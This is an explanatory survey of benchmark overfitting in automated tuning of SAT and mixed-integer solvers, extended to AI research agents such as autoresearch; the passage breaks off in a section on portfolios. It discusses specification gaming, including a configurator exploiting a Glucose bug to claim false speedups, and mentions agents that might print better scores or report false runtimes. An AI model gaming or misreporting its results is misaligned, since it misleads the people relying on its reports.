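# Benchmark overfitting in automated algorithm research: from solver tuning to AI agents

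## What does it mean to overfit an algorithm benchmark?

An algorithm benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring programs on them. Theory seldom predicts how fast a program will run on the problems people bring to it, so computer scientists compare programs by running them on benchmarks. A program is overfitted when its benchmark score improves by more than its performance on new problems does. Part of the improvement carries over in mild cases, but in bad ones the program does no better on new problems than it did before, or does worse.

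Since the mid-2000s, researchers have used programs called configurators to search for settings that make another program score well on a set of examples. AI research agents, which are language models that repeatedly edit code, run it and decide what to try next, now do a broader version of this job by rewriting the code itself. Much of the older evidence on overfitting comes from work on a single problem, Boolean satisfiability (SAT).

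### SAT and its solvers

SAT, short for satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether some choice of values makes a logical formula over true/false variables true. A small formula looks like this:

(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z)

Each bracket is a clause, and a solution must make at least one item in every clause true. If x is true, the clause (not x or z) forces z to be true, and (not y or not z) then forces y to be false. This assignment satisfies all three clauses, so the formula is satisfiable. Adding two more clauses, (x or z) and (not x or not z), would rule out this solution and the only other one, making the formula unsatisfiable.

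Three variables allow eight assignments, few enough to check by hand, but each extra variable doubles the number. Engineers translate questions from hardware and software verification, planning and scheduling into SAT, such as whether any input can drive a program into an error state. The resulting formulas are large. In one set of software-verification formulas used in *The Configurable SAT Solver Challenge (CSSC)* (Hutter, Lindauer and colleagues, 2017), the average was about 69,000 variables and 182,000 clauses.

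A solver is a program that takes such a formula, called an instance, and either finds a satisfying assignment or reports that none exists. Under the SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, every solver must print the assignment it found and, in the Main Track, back each "unsatisfiable" with a proof that a separate program can check. One wrong answer disqualifies the solver.

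Many solvers guess the value of a variable and follow the consequences. When they reach a contradiction, they record a new clause that rules out the combination of guesses that caused it. The developer has to decide how the solver picks the next variable, when it abandons its guesses and restarts, and how many recorded clauses it keeps. Keeping many clauses helps if similar contradictions recur, but otherwise slows the solver down. Other solvers start from a random assignment and flip one variable at a time, which can work well on random satisfiable formulas but can never show that a formula has no solution.

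Hoos, Hutter and Leyton-Brown (2021) conclude in *Automated Configuration and Selection of SAT Solvers* that no single best SAT solver exists, because different heuristics suit different types of instance. Developers therefore expose many choices of heuristic as parameters. Solvers entered in the 2013 challenge had between 2 and 241 parameters. The same settings tend to work well on instances from the same source or generator, which are called an instance family.

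### How a competition turns runtimes into a score

Some runs would go on for days, so a competition sets a time limit and has to decide what an unsolved instance costs. According to the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, the 2026 Main Track runs each solver on 300 to 600 instances with a limit of 5,000 seconds and ranks solvers by PAR-2. This is the average runtime, with each unsolved instance counted as twice the limit. Lower is better. Here are two imaginary solvers on five instances:

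| Instance | Solver A (seconds) | Solver B (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 900 |
| 2 | 100 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 400 | 1,500 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| 5 | unsolved, counts as 10,000 | 4,500 |
| PAR-2 | 2,502 | 2,100 |

Solver A loses even though it is faster on every instance it solves. If it had finished instance 5 after 4,990 seconds, ten seconds inside the limit, its score would have been 1,500 and it would have won easily. Much tuning work uses PAR-10, which counts an unsolved instance as ten times the limit and would give solver A a score of 10,502. On a small benchmark, a few instances close to the time limit can decide the ranking, and a lucky run on one of them can be mistaken for an improvement in the algorithm.

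### The problem that tuners and agents share

Write θ for a candidate. For a configurator, θ is a list of parameter values; for an AI agent it can be the whole text of a program. Write π₁, …, πₖ for the instances in the benchmark and c(θ, π) for the cost of running candidate θ on instance π, such as its runtime with the penalty for a timeout. The search tries to minimise the average cost

$$f(\theta) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} c(\theta, \pi_i).$$

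The user cares about the expected cost on instances still to come. If those come from a probability distribution D, that is

$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim D}\,[\,c(\theta, \pi)\,].$$

Suppose the search starts from a default θ₀ and returns θ̂. The measured gain is f(θ₀) − f(θ̂), the real gain is F(θ₀) − F(θ̂), and the amount of overfitting is the measured gain minus the real one.

Researchers cannot compute F exactly, but they can estimate it using spare instances. Hutter, Hoos and colleagues (2014), in *ParamILS*, a paper on an early general-purpose configurator, point out that the winner's score on the training instances is a biased estimate of its true cost, because the same instances were also used to select it. They therefore withheld a separate set of instances and random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) from the configurator. Instances used only to measure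 the final result are called held-out instances.

Suppose the default settings average 1,000 seconds on both sets, while the tuned settings average 400 on the training instances and 700 on the held-out ones. The gain measured on the training instances is 600 seconds, but only about 300 of that carries over to the held-out instances. Tuning was still worth doing, but reporting a gain of 600 seconds would overstate the improvement by a factor of about two.

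Now suppose the search had earlier found a candidate that scored 450 in training and 650 on the held-out instances, but dropped it for the one that scored 400. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025), which concerns the tuning of machine-learning settings, names the two losses in this example separately. The 300-second gap between the final candidate's two scores is "meta-overfitting". The 50 seconds by which that candidate is worse than the discarded one on the held-out instances are "overtuning". If every candidate's training score is too good by the same amount, there is meta-overfitting but no overtuning, because the search still ranks the candidates correctly and picks the best one. Meta-overfitting matters most to a reader who wants to know how large a published speed-up really is, and overtuning to a user deciding when to stop searching. The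 solver literature uses "over-tuning" more loosely, for any gain that fails to generalise.

Whether a solver has overfit depends on D, the distribution of instances it is meant to solve. Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter (2017), in *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration*, warn that a configurator's result is always specialised to the instances and performance measure used in tuning. A company that only checks one kind of circuit may want that specialisation, and it loses nothing it needs if its tuned solver slows down on scheduling problems. The same slowdown would be strong evidence against a claim to have found a better SAT solver, and testing on held-out circuit instances would not reveal it.

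### The agent loop

The *ParamILS* paper starts from a procedure people already followed by hand. They chose some settings, changed one at a time, kept each change that improved performance, and stopped when no single change helped. An AI research agent follows nearly the same steps, but changes code instead of settings.

1. The agent reads the current program and the record of earlier attempts.
2. It edits the code.
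3. It runs the new version against the test suite and gets a score.
4. If the score has improved, the edit stays. Otherwise the agent reverts it.
5. The agent goes back to the start, often for hours and with nobody watching.

AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch*, released in March 2026, is a minimal public example. It has three main files. The first prepares the data and contains the evaluation, and nobody changes it during a run. The second holds a small language model and its training code, and the agent may change anything in it. The third is a page of plain-English instructions that the human writes. Every experiment trains the model for exactly five minutes, so the agent runs about 12 an hour, or roughly 100 a night. The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text outside its training data, and lower is better. Tan's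 *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* reproduces a chart of 83 experiments, of which the loop kept 15.

The word "validation" can mislead here because the validation text is held out only from the language model's training. The agent's loop checks the model's score on that text after every experiment and keeps or discards code accordingly, so the text plays the same role for the agent as training instances do for a configurator. An unbiased estimate of the night's progress would need separate text that the loop never uses. *MAGNET* (2026), which describes a similar loop for building specialised models, notes that its own algorithm uses one evaluation set to analyse errors, choose between models and decide when to stop, and that reusing the set across many versions risks fitting the model to it.

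Some critics thought Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, the existing practice of automating the design and tuning of machine-learning models. Fortune (2026) reported the complaint but also noted that an agent can read research papers and form hypotheses about what to change, while AutoML systems tend to depend on random variation or evolutionary search. The critics have a point about overfitting, since both kinds of system minimise f(θ) when the goal is a low F(θ). But the range of candidates differs. One SAT solver that Eggensperger and colleagues mention has 214 parameters and about 10⁸⁶ possible configurations, all of them combinations of options that the developer wrote into the solver, whereas an agent can write code that nobody had listed as an option.

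### Three ways for a gain to be unreal

Selection bias is the inflation that comes from reporting the best of many noisy scores. *MedForge-RSI* (2026), a project on detecting fake medical images, compared several methods for a system to improve itself from experience. The best single result in the study was 87.0. Two more runs of the same method, with fresh streams of examples, scored 76.5 and 74.5. The average of the three runs was 79.3, no better than a control that learned nothing. Another method had a best run of 86.5 and averaged 84.0 over two runs, 4.5 points above the control. The two methods' best runs differed by only half a point, so repeated runs were needed to tell which method improved on the control.

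A candidate can also fit features of the test instances that future instances lack. Eggensperger and colleagues rebuilt an earlier experiment on the solver Lingeling, with only industrial formulas that reference solvers could finish in time in the training set and the harder ones in the test set. Tuning made Lingeling faster on the training formulas, but the improvement did not carry over to the harder ones, and the rank correlation between the tuned settings' scores on the two sets was only 0.15. Unlike the 87.0 in *MedForge-RSI*, this kind of gain can persist when the experiment is repeated, because the settings do suit the training formulas. A candidate can even fit the hardware it runs on. Karpathy notes that a fixed five-minute budget leads *autoresearch* to the best model for one's own machine, so results from different machines are not comparable.

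In practice these two causes overlap. The choice of a benchmark's 300 instances is partly luck, and a candidate that happens to suit them benefits just as it would from a favourable random seed.

Specification gaming means raising a measured score in a way the measure's designers did not intend. In 2012 Eggensperger's co-authors and their colleagues used a configurator to minimise the runtime of the solver Glucose, and it quickly found settings that seemed to beat the state of the art on industrial instances. The settings had triggered a bug that made Glucose declare some satisfiable formulas unsatisfiable, which can take much less time than solving them correctly.

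Gaming requires a flaw in the scoring, in this case the lack of any check on the answers. Selection bias and fitting to the instances require only a finite set of tests and a rule that keeps whatever scores best. Every score in the *MedForge-RSI* comparison and every Lingeling runtime could be correct for its own run, and the gains would still be unreal. If someone runs an unchanged solver under ten random seeds and reports the fastest run, the solver appears to have improved, even though nobody meant to deceive. Gaming does not require intent either, as the configurator in the Glucose case had none.

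These problems need different remedies. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes a loop that measures all scores outside the code its agents may edit, so that an agent cannot print a better score or report a false runtime. Each score still goes to the next agent as feedback, so the loop can still overfit its tests. Held-out instances can reveal that overfitting, but they can miss false scores. When Eggensperger and colleagues reconstructed the Glucose case, the faulty settings looked better on the held-out instances too, until they checked the answers.

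## How much did automatic tuning speed up solvers on unseen instances?

Automatic tuning often made SAT solvers several times faster on instances not used for tuning, and in a few cases hundreds of times faster. Nearly all of this evidence comes from new instances in the same family as the training instances. The gain depended heavily on how well the solver's default settings suited that family.

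### How configurators search

A configurator chooses which settings to try next and how many times to run the solver with each. It can try only a tiny fraction of the possible settings. Riss-4.27, the SAT solver with 214 parameters mentioned earlier, has about 5 × 10⁸⁶ of them. In two days of tuning another solver, Clasp, configurators averaged about 14,400 runs on one instance family and 1,800 on a harder one.

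ParamILS, which dates from 2007, automates the old habit of changing one setting at a time. In the *ParamILS* paper, Hutter and colleagues describe the search roughly as follows:

1. Score the default settings and ten random ones, and start from the best.
2. Try single-parameter changes in random order and accept the first that scores at least as well. Repeat until no single change helps.
3. Make three random changes at once, then climb again as in step 2.
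4. Keep the better of the old and new end points and return to step 3. About one time in a hundred, restart from random settings instead.

Step 3 is there because parameters interact. Two changes may help only when made together, and step 2 would never find such a pair.

The simplest version of ParamILS scores every candidate on the same N instances. A small N makes the search fast but leads to overfitting. When each candidate was scored on a single run, the search once chose settings that did worse than the default on new instances. If N is large, most of the search time is wasted on bad candidates. A second version, FocusedILS, therefore gives each new candidate only a few runs at first and adds more as long as it does at least as well as the candidate it is compared with. Both candidates are always compared on the same instances and random seeds, so neither can win by getting easier instances.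 By the end of a five-hour search, the best settings had typically been tested on 600 to 1,800 runs.

Early cut-offs save still more time. Suppose one candidate solves 100 instances in 10 seconds total, and a second is still working on its first instance after 10 seconds. The second can no longer win, so the configurator stops it and skips the other 99 instances. This never changes the result of a comparison. A more aggressive rule drops any candidate whose average time is certain to exceed twice that of the best settings so far, which can change the path of the search. When Hutter and his co-authors tuned the local-search solver SAPS on graph-colouring problems, the simple version of ParamILS completed 3 rounds of search without cut-offs, 12 with the safe rule and 219 with the aggressive one.

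*A Gender-Based Genetic Algorithm for the Automatic Configuration of Algorithms* (Ansótegui, Sellmann and Tierney, 2009) introduced GGA, a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of settings and randomly gives each member one of two genders. Members of one gender compete on performance. The winners mate with randomly chosen, untested members of the other gender, and each child mixes its parents' parameter values. Leaving one gender untested keeps variety in the population. GGA runs several competitors in parallel and stops the rest once the first ones finish. It starts with a handful of instances and adds more with each generation.

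*Sequential Model-Based Optimization for General Algorithm Configuration* (Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, 2011) introduced SMAC, which replaces local search with a predictive model. After some initial runs, SMAC fits a random forest, which averages the predictions of a set of decision trees. The forest predicts runtime from the parameter values and from features of the instance, such as its size or how a solver behaves on it in a short trial run. SMAC then picks untried settings that are predicted to be fast or whose predicted runtimes are very uncertain, along with some random ones. It runs each new candidate once, then two more times, then four more, and rejects it as soon as it falls behind the current best on the instances both have been run on. The first version did not cut runs off early, but later versions do.

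The fourth configurator, irace, relies on statistical tests. According to Hoos and colleagues, it runs a group of candidates on one instance after another and drops those that the results show to be worse. It then samples new candidates from ever narrower ranges around the parameter values that did well, and tests them in the same way. *The irace package* (2016) adds a rule to ensure that the settings irace returns are the ones it has tested on the most training instances. irace's developers discouraged using early versions to minimise runtime, but it has since gained a cut-off mechanism inspired by the one in ParamILS.

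The choice of configurator mattered less than one might expect. With early cut-offs, even random search came within 1% of ParamILS's simple version in two of five test scenarios, although it was clearly worse in two others. Quick, fair comparisons between configurations evidently account for a good part of tuning's success, though these results don't justify dismissing the search strategy altogether.

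### The solver Spear

Domagoj Babić wrote the SAT solver Spear to support Calysto, a tool that looks for bugs in programs without running them. He spent a week optimising it by hand, which included adjusting about twenty search parameters on a small set of fairly easy instances. In *Boosting Verification by Automatic Tuning of Decision Procedures* (2007), Hutter, Babić and colleagues then used ParamILS to tune a version of Spear with 26 parameters and about 8 × 10¹⁷ possible combinations of settings.

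The team used 754 hardware-verification instances from IBM and 604 software-verification instances generated by Calysto. They split each set in half, tuned on one half for two or three days with ten parallel copies of FocusedILS, and chose the settings with the best training score. All the results come from the other half.

Tuning cut Spear's mean runtime from 341 to 75 seconds on the IBM test instances, a factor of 4.5, and from 787 to 1.35 seconds on the software instances, a factor of over 500. These means cover only the instances that the default settings could solve. Tuned Spear also solved four more instances in each family, for totals of 291 out of 377 for IBM and all 302 for software. Hoos and colleagues later described the 500-fold gain as a reduction in PAR-10, but the original figure is a ratio of these plain means.

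A mean like this can depend on very few instances. MiniSat 2.0, a leading solver of the time, averaged 161 seconds over all 302 software instances but only 30 seconds over the 298 that untuned Spear could solve, so the other four must have accounted for about four-fifths of its total time. The comparison also shows that untuned Spear was a weak baseline. On those 298 instances, tuned Spear was about 22 times faster than MiniSat, which is still a big improvement but far less than 500 times. Babić's hand-tuning had used only small software instances, and the default settings performed badly on the hard ones.

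There are good reasons to think the gain was real, though. Calysto's formulas encode whether a program could follow a null pointer, and they represent that pointer as a string of "false" values. With the best settings for this family, the solver tried "false" first for every variable and restarted after only 50 contradictions. For the IBM instances, it worked best with less frequent restarts and a small share of random decisions. Settings that exploit how a generator builds its formulas should also work on new formulas from that generator.

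### The Configurable SAT Solver Challenge

Spear was one solver, and its developer helped choose the families. Hutter and colleagues put 21 entries through the same procedure in the Configurable SAT Solver Challenge, held in 2013 and 2014. They kept the choice of families secret until they announced the results. Each family had separate training and test instances, with at least 250 of each.

Every solver run had a five-minute limit. The organisers preferred many short runs to a few long ones, because earlier work suggested that competition results change little with shorter time limits but do change with fewer instances. Each configurator got two days per solver and family, on five processor cores in 2013 and four in 2014, and tried to minimise PAR-10. The organisers then ran all the resulting settings on the full training set and ran only the best one on the test set. The solver with the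 fewest unsolved test instances won.

The tuning budget was not quite equal in 2013. SMAC ran separately on each version of a solver's parameter list its developer submitted, so Clasp, with two versions, and Lingeling, with three, got more tuning than the rest. Between them, they won all three tracks. In 2014, the organisers gave every solver the same number of tuning experiments, and Clasp and Lingeling won those three tracks again.

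Here are some of the results on test instances:

| Solver | Family | Year | Test instances | Timeouts, default → tuned | PAR-10 in seconds, default → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingeling | Software verification (SWV) | 2013 | 302 | 0 → 0 | 3.32 → 0.16 |
| Lingeling | Circuit Fuzz | 2013 | 302 | 39 → 20 | 409 → 241 |
| Lingeling | Hardware model checking (BMC) | 2013 | 302 | 28 → 26 | 302 → 282 |
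| Lingeling | IBM hardware | 2013 | 302 | 69 → 69 | 694 → 692 |
| Clasp | Graph isomorphism | 2013 | 351 | 42 → 6 | 362 → 65 |
| Clasp | N-Rooks | 2014 | 351 | 81 → 0 | 705 → 5 |
| ProbSAT | Random 5-SAT | 2014 | 250 | 250 → 0 | 3,000 → 2 |

The SWV instances from the Spear experiment had become easy enough for Lingeling to solve them all with its default settings, but tuning still made it 20 times faster. N-Rooks formulas describe the impossible task of fitting one rook too many on a chessboard. Tuning reduced Clasp's timeouts on these formulas from 81 to none.

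ProbSAT improved the most in the challenge, by a factor of 1,500, but the scoring inflates that figure. With its default settings, it hit the 300-second limit on every instance, and PAR-10 counts each of those runs as 3,000 seconds. The tuned solver averaged less than 2 seconds, so we can safely conclude only that tuning made it at least 150 times faster. ProbSAT has just nine parameters, so a big gain does not require an enormous space of settings.

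Tuning also changed the rankings. Lingeling would have come fourth in the 2013 industrial track with default settings, but came first after tuning. In the random track that year, Clasp rose from sixth to first, while the three solvers with the best defaults finished fourth, fifth and sixth. Tuning cut ProbSAT's timeouts from 284 to 4, which moved it from fourth to first in its 2014 track.

Some of these wins were narrow. In the industrial track, Lingeling timed out on 115 of 1,208 test instances and Riss3g on 117. The top three solvers in the random track solved the same number of instances and differed only in speed. The exact ranking matters less than how much tuning shifted the results. Comparing solvers at their default settings partly measures how much effort each developer put into those defaults, and for which instances.

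### Why the hardware families barely moved

Automatic tuning barely sped up Lingeling on the two hardware families, IBM and BMC. Hutter and colleagues point out that these resemble the instances Lingeling's developer had used to set the defaults. This suggests that the developer had already achieved most of the possible speedup by hand.

The BMC results fit this explanation well. Tuning cut Clasp's timeouts there from 66 to 42 and those of another solver, Forl-nodrup, from 50 to 36, so the family left plenty of room for improvement. Lingeling's timeouts fell only from 28 to 26, but no other solver, even after tuning, had as few timeouts as Lingeling did with its default settings.

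A simpler explanation for the IBM family is that the instances left unsolved may have been too hard for these solvers. In 2013, seven of the ten ranked solvers handled the family reasonably well, with between 69 and 77 timeouts before tuning, and none of them gained more than one instance from it. When the organisers reran the six industrial solvers of 2014 with a limit of 5,000 seconds, at least 64 of the 302 instances remained unsolved in every run.

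The 64 instances were counted separately for each solver and may not be the same formulas each time, but the totals are so similar that most of the formulas probably are the same. When a family contains only easy and nearly impossible instances, tuning can do little to reduce timeouts, whatever the defaults. Spear's result on IBM instances fits this too, since it solved only four more instances despite a 4.5-fold speedup.

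Lingeling's better result on Circuit Fuzz may exaggerate the gain from tuning, because the organisers built that family by generating random circuits and discarding every formula that Lingeling could solve within a second. Removing those easy formulas makes the untuned solver look worse. The filtering cannot fully explain the gains on this family, though, because tuning also cut timeouts for Clasp and Forl-nodrup by about a third.

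### How well training scores predicted test scores

After the 2014 challenge, the organisers drew 100 random settings for Clasp and measured each on both the training and the test instances of N-Rooks. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.99. Terrible settings do badly on any set of instances, so a high correlation over all 100 settings is not very informative. The correlation among good settings matters more, because a configurator chooses among those. Among the best fifth, it was still 0.98 on N-Rooks but only 0.49 on LABS, a family where tuning failed to help Clasp on the test instances.

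About 20% of the random settings also beat Clasp's default on N-Rooks. This helps to explain how a few thousand runs can be enough to improve on the default in a space of some 10⁴⁹ settings, since the configurator does not have to find the best one.

The *ParamILS* experiments also support choosing by training score. Hutter and colleagues ran the configurator 25 times on each of five combinations of solver and instance family, and tested the resulting settings on 1,000 unseen instances per family. The run with the best training score tended to do better than the others on the test instances. Its settings improved PAR-10 over the default in all five cases, by factors ranging from about 1.5 for Spear to nearly 80 for SAPS, both on graph colouring.

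### How far the gains reached

The gains from tuning on short runs mostly held under a longer time limit. In the 5,000-second rerun, all six industrial solvers still had fewer timeouts in total with the settings tuned under a five-minute limit. For example, Clasp's fell from 104 to 90 and Lingeling's from 82 to 78. The rankings were less stable, and Clasp fell from third under the five-minute limit to last under the longer one.

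Tuning gave more modest speedups on mixed collections. Before tuning Spear for each family, Hutter and colleagues had tuned it on 300 instances, mostly from past SAT competitions. The geometric mean speedup on 106 held-out instances from the same mixture was 21%. These general settings also helped on the two verification families, cutting the mean runtime on IBM instances from 341 to 223 seconds. Tuning specifically for IBM instances then cut the mean to 96 seconds on the instances that both versions solved, and tuning for the software family made Spear faster there by another factor of 24. The gain was similarly modest for Donald Knuth's solver sat13, which ParamILS made 1.4 times faster on a diverse benchmark, according to Hoos and colleagues. Some of that benchmark was over a thousand times harder than the training instances.

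Many users only need to solve one family of problems. In 2016 and 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission ran an auction to buy back radio spectrum from broadcasters, and had to check repeatedly whether the remaining stations could fit into fewer channels without interference. The best single solver handled about 80% of representative problems within a minute, and running the best 20 solvers in parallel raised that only to about 82%. A parallel set of eight solvers that SMAC had helped to tune for these problems reached 96%.

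## When did the gains from tuning disappear on new instances?

Most of the known failures come from experiments where the training set was small or mixed, or where the test instances were of a different kind from the training instances. In a few others, the default settings were already so good that the configurator could improve on them only slightly.

### The first reports

The warning came from researchers working on metaheuristics, general search methods, such as ant colony optimisation, that users must adapt to each problem. In his doctoral thesis, *The Problem of Tuning Metaheuristics as seen from a Machine Learning Perspective* (2004), Mauro Birattari argued that tuning is a machine-learning problem. In *Towards a theory of practice in metaheuristics design* (2006), Birattari, Zlochin and Dorigo urged researchers to keep tuning instances clearly separate from evaluation instances.

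*Automatic Algorithm Configuration based on Local Search* (Hutter, Hoos and Stützle, 2007) distinguishes over-confidence from over-tuning. Over-confidence is the gap between training and test scores, which Schneider and colleagues call meta-overfitting. Over-tuning, in the paper's sense, means that further tuning makes the settings worse on new runs. According to the paper, Birattari had demonstrated only a very small over-tuning effect, and had needed a billion "pseudo-runs" to do so. The paper's own experiments with an early version of ParamILS found much larger effects.

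The researchers tuned the local-search solver Saps on a single formula that encodes the problem of completing a partly filled Latin square. ParamILS ran each setting once and kept the one that needed the fewest search steps. The researchers repeated the whole search 100 times and tested the best settings found so far with 1,000 new runs on the same formula. Training and test scores diverged as tuning continued. Longer tuning also seemed to make test scores worse, mostly in the less lucky searches.

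Using 100 runs per setting gave much better results but did not remove the over-confidence. The settings chosen by the simple version of ParamILS took about 8,700 steps in training but 10,900 on new runs, so the training score was about 20% too low. Those chosen by FocusedILS, which gives promising settings more runs, took 10,200 in training and 10,600 on new runs. The simple version's settings were still almost as good as those from FocusedILS, and the default settings needed 85,500 steps, nearly eight times as many.

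### Lucky seeds

Eggensperger and colleagues later ran a similar experiment with SMAC, again on one Latin-square formula, so only the random seeds differed between training and test. In three variants, SMAC scored every setting on a fixed set of 1, 10 or 100 seeds. In the fourth, it used its normal procedure, which runs the most promising settings on more and more seeds. The researchers ran each variant ten times and tested the resulting settings on 1,000 other seeds.

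With one seed, SMAC quickly reached the best training results of all four variants, but the gain did not carry over to the test seeds. With 10 or 100 seeds, SMAC searched more slowly but found settings that generalised better. SMAC's normal procedure was fast and had the best test results.

Saps makes some of its choices at random, so the number of steps it needs on one formula varies from run to run. Fixing the seed makes each run repeatable, but a setting can still do well by luck. A small change to a parameter can lead the solver through a different sequence of steps, so trying hundreds of settings on one seed is a bit like running one setting hundreds of times with different seeds and keeping the shortest run.

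Seeds take no effort to generate, but good instances are often scarce. Eggensperger and colleagues therefore recommend tuning across many seeds and, when there are few test instances, running each one with several seeds. They expect settings that fail on new seeds to fail on new instances too.

Extra seeds are a poor substitute for extra instances, though. Suppose a configurator tests a setting on k instances, with r runs on each. The variance of the average cost is

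$$\frac{\sigma_I^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{kr},$$

where σ_I² is the variance between instances and σ_R² is the variance between runs on the same instance. If the total number of runs, kr, is fixed, the second term stays the same and the first is smallest when r = 1. Birattari proved that one run on each of many instances is the best use of a fixed number of runs, and ParamILS follows this rule until it runs out of instances. In the Saps experiments k was 1, so even a perfect result on 1,000 new seeds would not have shown that the settings suited other formulas.

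### Mixed sources and harder test instances

Eggensperger and colleagues cite tuning Clasp on N-Rooks as a success. With 484 training instances from that family, 16 separate SMAC searches reliably found large speedups.

They contrast this with Lingeling, whose gains from tuning on easier industrial formulas did not carry over to harder ones. The formulas came from mixed sources, and the team that first used this benchmark had put the hard ones in the test set instead of splitting at random. The rank correlation between training and test scores was 0.15, compared with 0.99 for N-Rooks.

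These figures exaggerate the contrast a little. The 0.15 for Lingeling covers only settings that SMAC had already tuned, in 16 searches, while the 0.99 for N-Rooks covers random settings, some of them terrible. The best fifth of the random settings is a fairer comparison, and the N-Rooks correlation there is still 0.98. With only 16 searches, the true correlation for Lingeling could be anywhere from slightly negative to fairly strong. There is stronger evidence that the speedup did not carry over to new instances.

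The experiment does not show whether the mixture of sources or the harder test set caused the poor result, because both were present. Harder test instances alone do not always erase the gains from tuning. In the 2007 experiments, Hutter and colleagues tuned Saps for an hour on graph-colouring formulas that it typically solved in five to ten seconds with its default settings. On 500 formulas from the full class, the default solver took 263 seconds on average, while the tuned solver took 0.43 seconds.

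Those formulas were all of one fairly uniform type. In the industrial set, the hard formulas probably came from some sources more than others, so removing them would have changed the mix of sources as well as the difficulty.

### Families where the default was hard to beat

Tuning can also fail when all instances come from one source. In the Configurable SAT Solver Challenge, it made Clasp slightly worse on LABS, a family of formulas about binary sequences that resemble shifted copies of themselves as little as possible. Hutter and colleagues later tried this case again with 32 SMAC searches of ten days each, which Eggensperger and colleagues describe as twice as many searches with five times the budget.

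| Clasp on LABS | Training timeouts | Test timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 86 | 87 |
| Tuned in the challenge | 87 | 93 |
| Tuned later with the larger budget | 83 | 88 |

The first attempt failed even on the training set. This can happen when time runs out before the configurator has tried the leading settings on all the training instances.

The longer search improved the training score by three timeouts but did not improve the test score. Clasp's default was already very good on LABS. None of the 100 random settings that Hutter and colleagues tried there beat it, whereas some beat the default on N-Rooks. Among the better settings, the training score also predicted the test score only moderately well.

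Two local-search solvers also timed out more often on new random formulas after tuning, even though each family of formulas came from a single generator. Tuning raised test timeouts from 3 to 6 for CSCCSat2014 on one family and from 6 to 7 for YalSAT on another. Hutter and colleagues attribute both results to over-tuning and note that the default settings already suited these formulas well.

These losses are small, and one extra timeout in 250 instances could easily be due to chance. I count them as failures to improve the solver rather than as serious harm. When hardly any setting is truly better than the default, the one that looks best in training probably does so by luck.

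### Other machines and longer time limits

Runtime also depends on the hardware. Early in SMAC's development, its developers found that one solver's runtimes changed by up to 20% depending on whether they gave it the absolute or the relative path to the same file. The number of search steps stayed the same, but the solver stored the path in memory, and the path's length affected how often the processor found the data it needed in its cache.

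To see whether hardware affects tuning results, Eggensperger and colleagues tuned three solvers for Circuit Fuzz formulas on Amazon's cloud (AWS) and on a cluster at the University of Freiburg. The processors differed in speed and cache size. For each solver and system, they ran SMAC 12 times, picked the settings with the best training score, and tested them on the same system.

| Tuned solver | PAR-10 on AWS (rank) | PAR-10 on cluster (rank) |
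|---|---|---|
| Clasp | 215 (2nd) | 193 (1st) |
| Minisat-HACK-999ED | 187 (1st) | 205 (2nd) |
| Lingeling | 231 (3rd) | 208 (3rd) |

The differences are modest, and the researchers warn that a rerun could give different numbers because each score comes from the best of 12 searches. They could not afford to repeat the AWS experiment, so they ran the AWS-tuned settings on the cluster, where Minisat-HACK-999ED fell from first place to last. This is better evidence that hardware matters, because the settings were the same on both systems.

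Still, the experiment compared tuned solvers with each other, not with their default settings. It shows that the ranking can change, which matters when choosing a solver, but not that the speedups disappeared. An earlier preliminary study found that settings tuned in the cloud could work well on another machine.

A longer time limit can also undo a gain. The settings from the SAT challenge mostly kept their advantage under a longer limit, but Hutter and colleagues had a worse result with CPLEX, a commercial solver for mixed-integer programs, which are optimisation problems where some variables must be whole numbers. One tuned configuration kept its advantage on unseen instances with a limit of 300 seconds but not with a limit of 3,600 seconds.

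### How many instances are enough?

Eggensperger and colleagues suggest that 50 training instances might be enough for a uniform family. For a fairly mixed set, they recommend at least 300, and more than 1,000 if possible. They also recommend that the default settings solve about three-quarters of the training instances within the time limit, because a configurator gets no information from instances on which every setting times out.

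Throwing out the hardest instances would meet that last target, but it biases the training set towards easy ones, as in the Lingeling case. Eggensperger and colleagues point to another approach, which uses three sets of instances. The configurator tunes on easy instances, the user picks among the resulting settings by their performance on harder ones, and a third set of hard instances provides the final test.

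The numbers are rules of thumb, and using them requires knowing whether a set is uniform. Eggensperger and colleagues consider a set uniform if settings that do well on some of its instances also tend to do well on the others. Instances from a common source are more likely to meet this condition, but LABS shows that a common source doesn't guarantee it. When they wrote, no configurator checked for uniformity automatically. A user can check roughly by running some random settings on two halves of the training set and seeing whether the best ones rank similarly on both.

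Small training sets can work when the search compares only a few candidates. *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback* (2026) describes two experiments that tuned SCIP, another solver for mixed-integer programs, on training instances written by a language model. In the first, on facility-location problems, tuning cut the mean solving time on 24 held-out instances by 16% (95% confidence interval about 6% to 26%).

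In the second experiment, the researchers picked the best of ten SCIP configurations on generated maximum-cut problems and applied it unchanged to a different type of problem, 40 combinatorial auctions of the same size. It solved 35 within ten seconds, while the default solved 14. The winning configuration turned off cutting planes, which are extra constraints that a solver adds to narrow the search. Tuning directly on auction problems led to the same choice. Turning off a whole component is a coarse change that may help on many small problems with a short time limit, so I would not expect a finely tuned combination of 75 parameters to transfer as easily.

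### Portfolios and per-instance selection

If no single configuration suits a mixed set of instances, the usual remedy is to keep several. The simplest portfolio runs them in parallel and stops when one finishes, as the eight-solver portfolio for the US spectrum auction did. A selector instead uses the features of each new instance to predict which configuration will do best, then runs that one.

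*BenLOC* (Li, He et al., 2025) describes two early systems of this kind. ISAC groups training instances by features such as their size and types of constraint, then uses GGA to tune the solver separately for each group. A new instance gets the settings of the group it most resembles. Hydra-MIP builds a portfolio one configuration at a time. Both avoid using one compromise configuration for every instance, but they tune each configuration on less data, and the selector that picks a configuration for each instance can also overfit.

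Li and colleagues measured how much a perfect selector could gain. They ran the commercial solver COPT on four collections that each contain one type of mixed-integer program, and on MIPLIB 2017, the field's standard library, which contains many types. The percentages are the solving time each choice saves compared with the default.

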